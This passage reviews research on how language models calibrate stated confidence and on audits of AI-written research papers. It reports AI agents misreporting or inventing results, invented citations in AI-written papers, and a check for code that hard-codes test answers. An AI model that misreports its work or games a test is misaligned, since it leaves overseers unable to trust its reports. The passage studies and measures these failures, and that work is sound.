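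Xu and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5 7B. The earlier number was better calibrated in all four, although the later one ranked answers slightly better in some. In every layer, probes also predicted correctness better from the hidden states at the earlier number than from those at the later one.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the earlier number, in cases where the agent had answered wrongly, with the average from cases it had answered correctly. This raised the later number by up to 0.36 points on a single-digit scale. Making the same change at the end of the answer raised it by at most 0.07. The later number therefore seems to depend more on the earlier number than on the answer. If the same is true of reports with a percentage after every sentence, some of those percentages may mostly reflect earlier ones.

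DualStake is also the name of their training method, which rewards each number by

R = (2q − 1) × c

where c is the stated confidence, kept between 0.1 and 0.9, and q is the overlap between the answer and a reference answer, from 0 to 1. A correct answer at 0.9 earns 0.9 and a wrong one loses 0.9.

This reward gives the model an incentive to exaggerate its confidence, which LoVeC's logarithmic reward avoids. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 on average, but stating 0.9 earns 0.18. The limits at 0.1 and 0.9 restrict how far the model can exaggerate but don't remove the incentive.

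The results are still much better than those of ordinary reinforcement learning. On eight sets of questions, Qwen2.5 7B's average calibration error fell from 0.518 to 0.178 and its AUROC for answer confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.71, while accuracy stayed at about 37%. The Brier score improved from 0.497 to 0.220, but a model that always gave its accuracy on each set as its confidence would have scored about 0.21. Training removed most of the overconfidence and improved the ranking of answers, but the model's stated confidences are not yet useful as probabilities.

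All these tests evaluated short answers, which counted as correct only if they exactly matched a reference. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where it would rarely find the conflicting studies and unpublished results that make research claims hard to judge.

### Two AI-written papers and the experts who rejected them

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the whole research process by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They surveyed the literature, debugged their computing set-up, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote papers. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They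 rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The paper that got a 1 was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the old, and the agent's task was to find an alarm based on what happens inside the model. The agent tried a handful of internal signals, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failures to a general impossibility. He didn't dispute the measurements, and in his own experience those signals don't work either.

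In the other paper, the agent tested whether developers can control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. It fine-tuned models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of formal vocabulary. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this measure weak and potentially circular, because training on formal text could raise the count of those words and make the control look better than it was. Claim 4 of the sycophancy paragraph raises the same worry about its test set. Africa also thought the agent had hand-picked its five main traits, and noted that the findings did not extend to ten.

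In both papers, the results held up fairly well, and the worst problems were in how the conclusions were drawn from them. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft. One agent gave up its main claim after running a fairer test that contradicted it.

#### Whether the text signalled doubt

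Both papers contained many caveats, but these did little to help readers. Africa described the prose as "dense and heavily hedged", often so much that he couldn't tell what the agent had done or found. The researchers had already asked the agents to make their papers more readable. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for stating its limitations, which he thought it sometimes overstated, but he couldn't quickly pick out what was important. The paper still presented the general impossibility as one of its main contributions.

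How the agents handled criticism helps explain this. When an AI reviewer attacked the design of an experiment, the agents usually kept the design and added a caveat. After many rounds of this, a paper has caveats everywhere, and counting them does little to identify the weakest claim. Method C in the table of ten claims has the same problem, since it gave every claim 60%.

The AI reviewers had noticed the weak steps. In the last internal review of the TabPFN paper, they pointed out that six failed statistics don't establish that the model's internals offer no advantage, which is essentially Nguyen's objection. In the last review of the other paper, they questioned whether a fixed word list could measure a trait. But they also made many minor remarks, and the agents gave all the remarks similar weight. A confidence score for each claim might have helped if it ranked the claims well.

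The internal reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but their usual verdict of "weak reject" was too generous for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers could have recognised a good one.

When the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same failures. The study is small, with only two research questions, and the reviewers had already answered those questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The study did not measure the model's confidence in individual claims, so it can't show whether the model had any internal doubt about the leap when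 writing it.

### Audits of AI-written papers

Other systems make more basic mistakes. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers on five problems in computer systems, 15 from each of five automated research systems. One of these research systems, also called ScientistOne, is their own.

| Check | The four other systems | ScientistOne |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code gives the reported score | in as few as 42% of papers | 12 of 12 papers |
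| The cited works exist | up to 21% of references invented | none of 337 invented |
| The code does what the paper describes | in 20% to 80% of papers | 14 of 15 papers |

A further check looked for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by hard-coding the answers to known test cases.

The same team designed ScientistOne and the audit, so its good results are not surprising. The sample is also small: a system whose scores failed to reproduce 22% of the time would still pass 12 out of 12 checks about one time in twenty. The figures for whether methods matched their code come from majority votes among language models, so they depend on the models' judgment.

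Meng and colleagues divide claims into citations, numbers, methods and conclusions. They require a conclusion to follow from the other claims by verifiable reasoning, but none of their checks tests whether it does. The reference check also tests only whether the cited work exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The audit therefore measures invention and misdescription more than overclaiming. The TabPFN paper could have passed it, because the agent supplied code to reproduce every result and the fault was in the inference.

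Several other audits have similar limits. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a tool that reads and runs the code behind an AI-written paper to look for mismatches with the text. It leaves finer auditing of individual claims to future work. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports no substantive mismatch between one generated report and its code, settings, citation files and figures, but keeps that check separate from its audit of claims. *FactReview* (2026) also runs a paper's code to test its empirical claims. It ranked first on five of seven measures in a comparison of AI reviewers on 300 papers.

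*ARIS* (2026) comes closer to judging interpretations. It gives every experimental claim one of three verdicts (supported, partially supported or invalidated) and records the evidence for each in a ledger. If the experiment behind a claim has failed an earlier integrity check, the claim can't count as fully supported until somebody resolves the problem. This simple rule passes doubt from a premise to the claims that rest on it, following the evidence rather than the order of the sentences. But "partially supported" could describe a claim that is 90% likely or one that is 40% likely, so a reader can't combine several such verdicts into a probability for the conclusion.

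### Weakening a claim instead of hedging it

If a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, a writer can express less confidence in it or replace it with a smaller claim. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, develops a framework for the second option. In this framework a claim has a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary (where it applies) and a status such as "possible" or "demonstrated". Evidence E licenses a claim C when the support it provides covers what the claim requires:

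Sup(E, C) ≥ Req(C)

To correct an overstatement, a writer replaces it with the strongest claim that the evidence supports and that is no stronger than the original. Li calls this calibration, but it is unrelated to how often claims made at a given confidence are correct.

One of Li's examples is the claim that the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, "autonomously performs scientific discovery". The evidence is that it can generate ideas, write code, run experiments and draft manuscripts, and that its work has received workshop-level reviews in a restricted setting. The corrected claim is that it automates substantial parts of producing machine-learning research and can write workshop-level manuscripts under constrained conditions. This replaces "discovery" with producing papers, narrows science to machine learning, and adds the test conditions.

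These changes alter the claim itself rather than hedge it. "The AI Scientist probably performs scientific discovery" would still be a claim about discovery, and a workshop review is poor evidence for that claim, however confidently it is stated.

Li also proposes a ladder of seven levels. Level 0 is a hypothesis that an AI has proposed, level 2 is support within one team's own experiments, level 4 is a causal mechanism, and level 6 is readiness for use. The sycophancy experiment reaches about level 2, since the same team tested both model families. Claim 5, that the method removes the tendency, is about mechanism and needs about level 4, and the recommendation in claim 6 needs level 6. If the levels serve as scores, the evidence falls short by 2 for claim 5 and by 4 for claim 6. The strongest version of claim 5 that the evidence supports would be something like "Fine-tuning lowered the sycophancy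 rate on our test set in models from two families".

The framework is conceptual, as Li says. The paper includes a simulation only as an illustration, and it doesn't test experimentally whether two people would place a claim on the same level. Li also writes that much of the evidence from AI science systems is at levels 1 to 3, while public descriptions can drift towards levels 4 to 6. This is plausible but isn't based on a count.

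Weakening a claim also removes useful information. The team in the example still has to decide whether to use the method on its next model, so it needs to know how likely claim 5 is. The licensed version doesn't include that probability. A report could state the weaker claim as its finding and give a probability for the stronger one.

#### Results with and without formal proofs

Li notes that a proof checked by a trusted program can justify accepting a theorem without any replication. But one body of work may include both checked and unchecked proofs. For example, an AI model might write several hundred mathematics manuscripts, some with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and others with only ordinary written proofs that nobody has checked yet.

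One confidence figure for the whole collection would be too low for the formally checked theorems and possibly too high for the rest. The checked theorems can't show how reliable the other results are, because selecting results with valid formal proofs excludes false theorems, the errors a reader wants to know about. A formal proof also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or important.

### The evidence by type of claim

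The evidence is uneven across kinds of claim. Results and citations have the clearest tests, because a program can rerun code and look up references. The two rejected papers are the most direct evidence on interpretations. *VIALS* (2026) adds some evidence from another field, the life sciences. Its benchmark asks models questions that require interpreting figures, and has them rate their confidence from 1 to 5. At most 30% of the answers that a model rated 4 or 5 were correct.

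| Type of claim | What researchers found in AI-written research | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Reported scores reproduced in 42% to 100% of papers, depending on the system | a confidence score for each result |
| Citation | Up to 21% of references invented, none from the best system | whether the cited work supports the sentence |
| Causal or general interpretation | Experts found serious faults in both rejected papers | rates over many papers |
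| Judgment of importance | Both experts rated significance 2 out of 4, and AI reviewers were too lenient overall | cases where the work was important |
| Recommendation | In one paper, the expert expected an existing method to beat the recommended one | nearly everything, including later outcomes |

A research system's reliability on one type of claim is weak evidence of its reliability on others. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues reported their experiments honestly but misjudged what followed from them. If a team calibrated its confidence scores on results and citations, which are easier to label, and then applied them to interpretations, it would probably trust the interpretations too much.

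### The nearest work to a direct test

No study seems to have measured a model's confidence in every claim of an AI-written research argument and compared it with expert verdicts, though the literature is growing fast and one may exist. Some related studies have done only part of this.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline for model responses in general. The pipeline extracts claims of up to 15 words, scores each one, and rescales the scores using held-out examples. It can also give the whole response a single score, which is the mean or the minimum of the claim scores. The paper shows how to build such a pipeline for closed models, but a mean or a minimum doesn't account for which claims a conclusion depends on.

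*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence in either a whole report or each sentence. Calibration was harder for sentences than for whole reports. When the researchers kept only the sentences with the top confidence score, a standard measure of report quality fell from 0.262 to 0.097, because the filter also removed uncertain findings that could have been correct. This supports flagging doubtful sentences for a reader instead of deleting them. However, a radiology report mostly lists what is visible in an image, so its sentences resemble claims 1 and 3 of the sycophancy paragraph more than claim 5.

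DeepFact, the fact-checking study described earlier, has expert labels for 944 claims related to AI-written research reports, but it used them to test fact-checkers, not the confidence of the model that wrote the reports. Yuan and colleagues have a confidence score after most sentences of a report but no labels. A first direct test could apply several confidence-scoring methods to claims that experts have already labelled. It would also need labels for recommendations and unstated premises, which there is little reason to include in a fact-checking benchmark.
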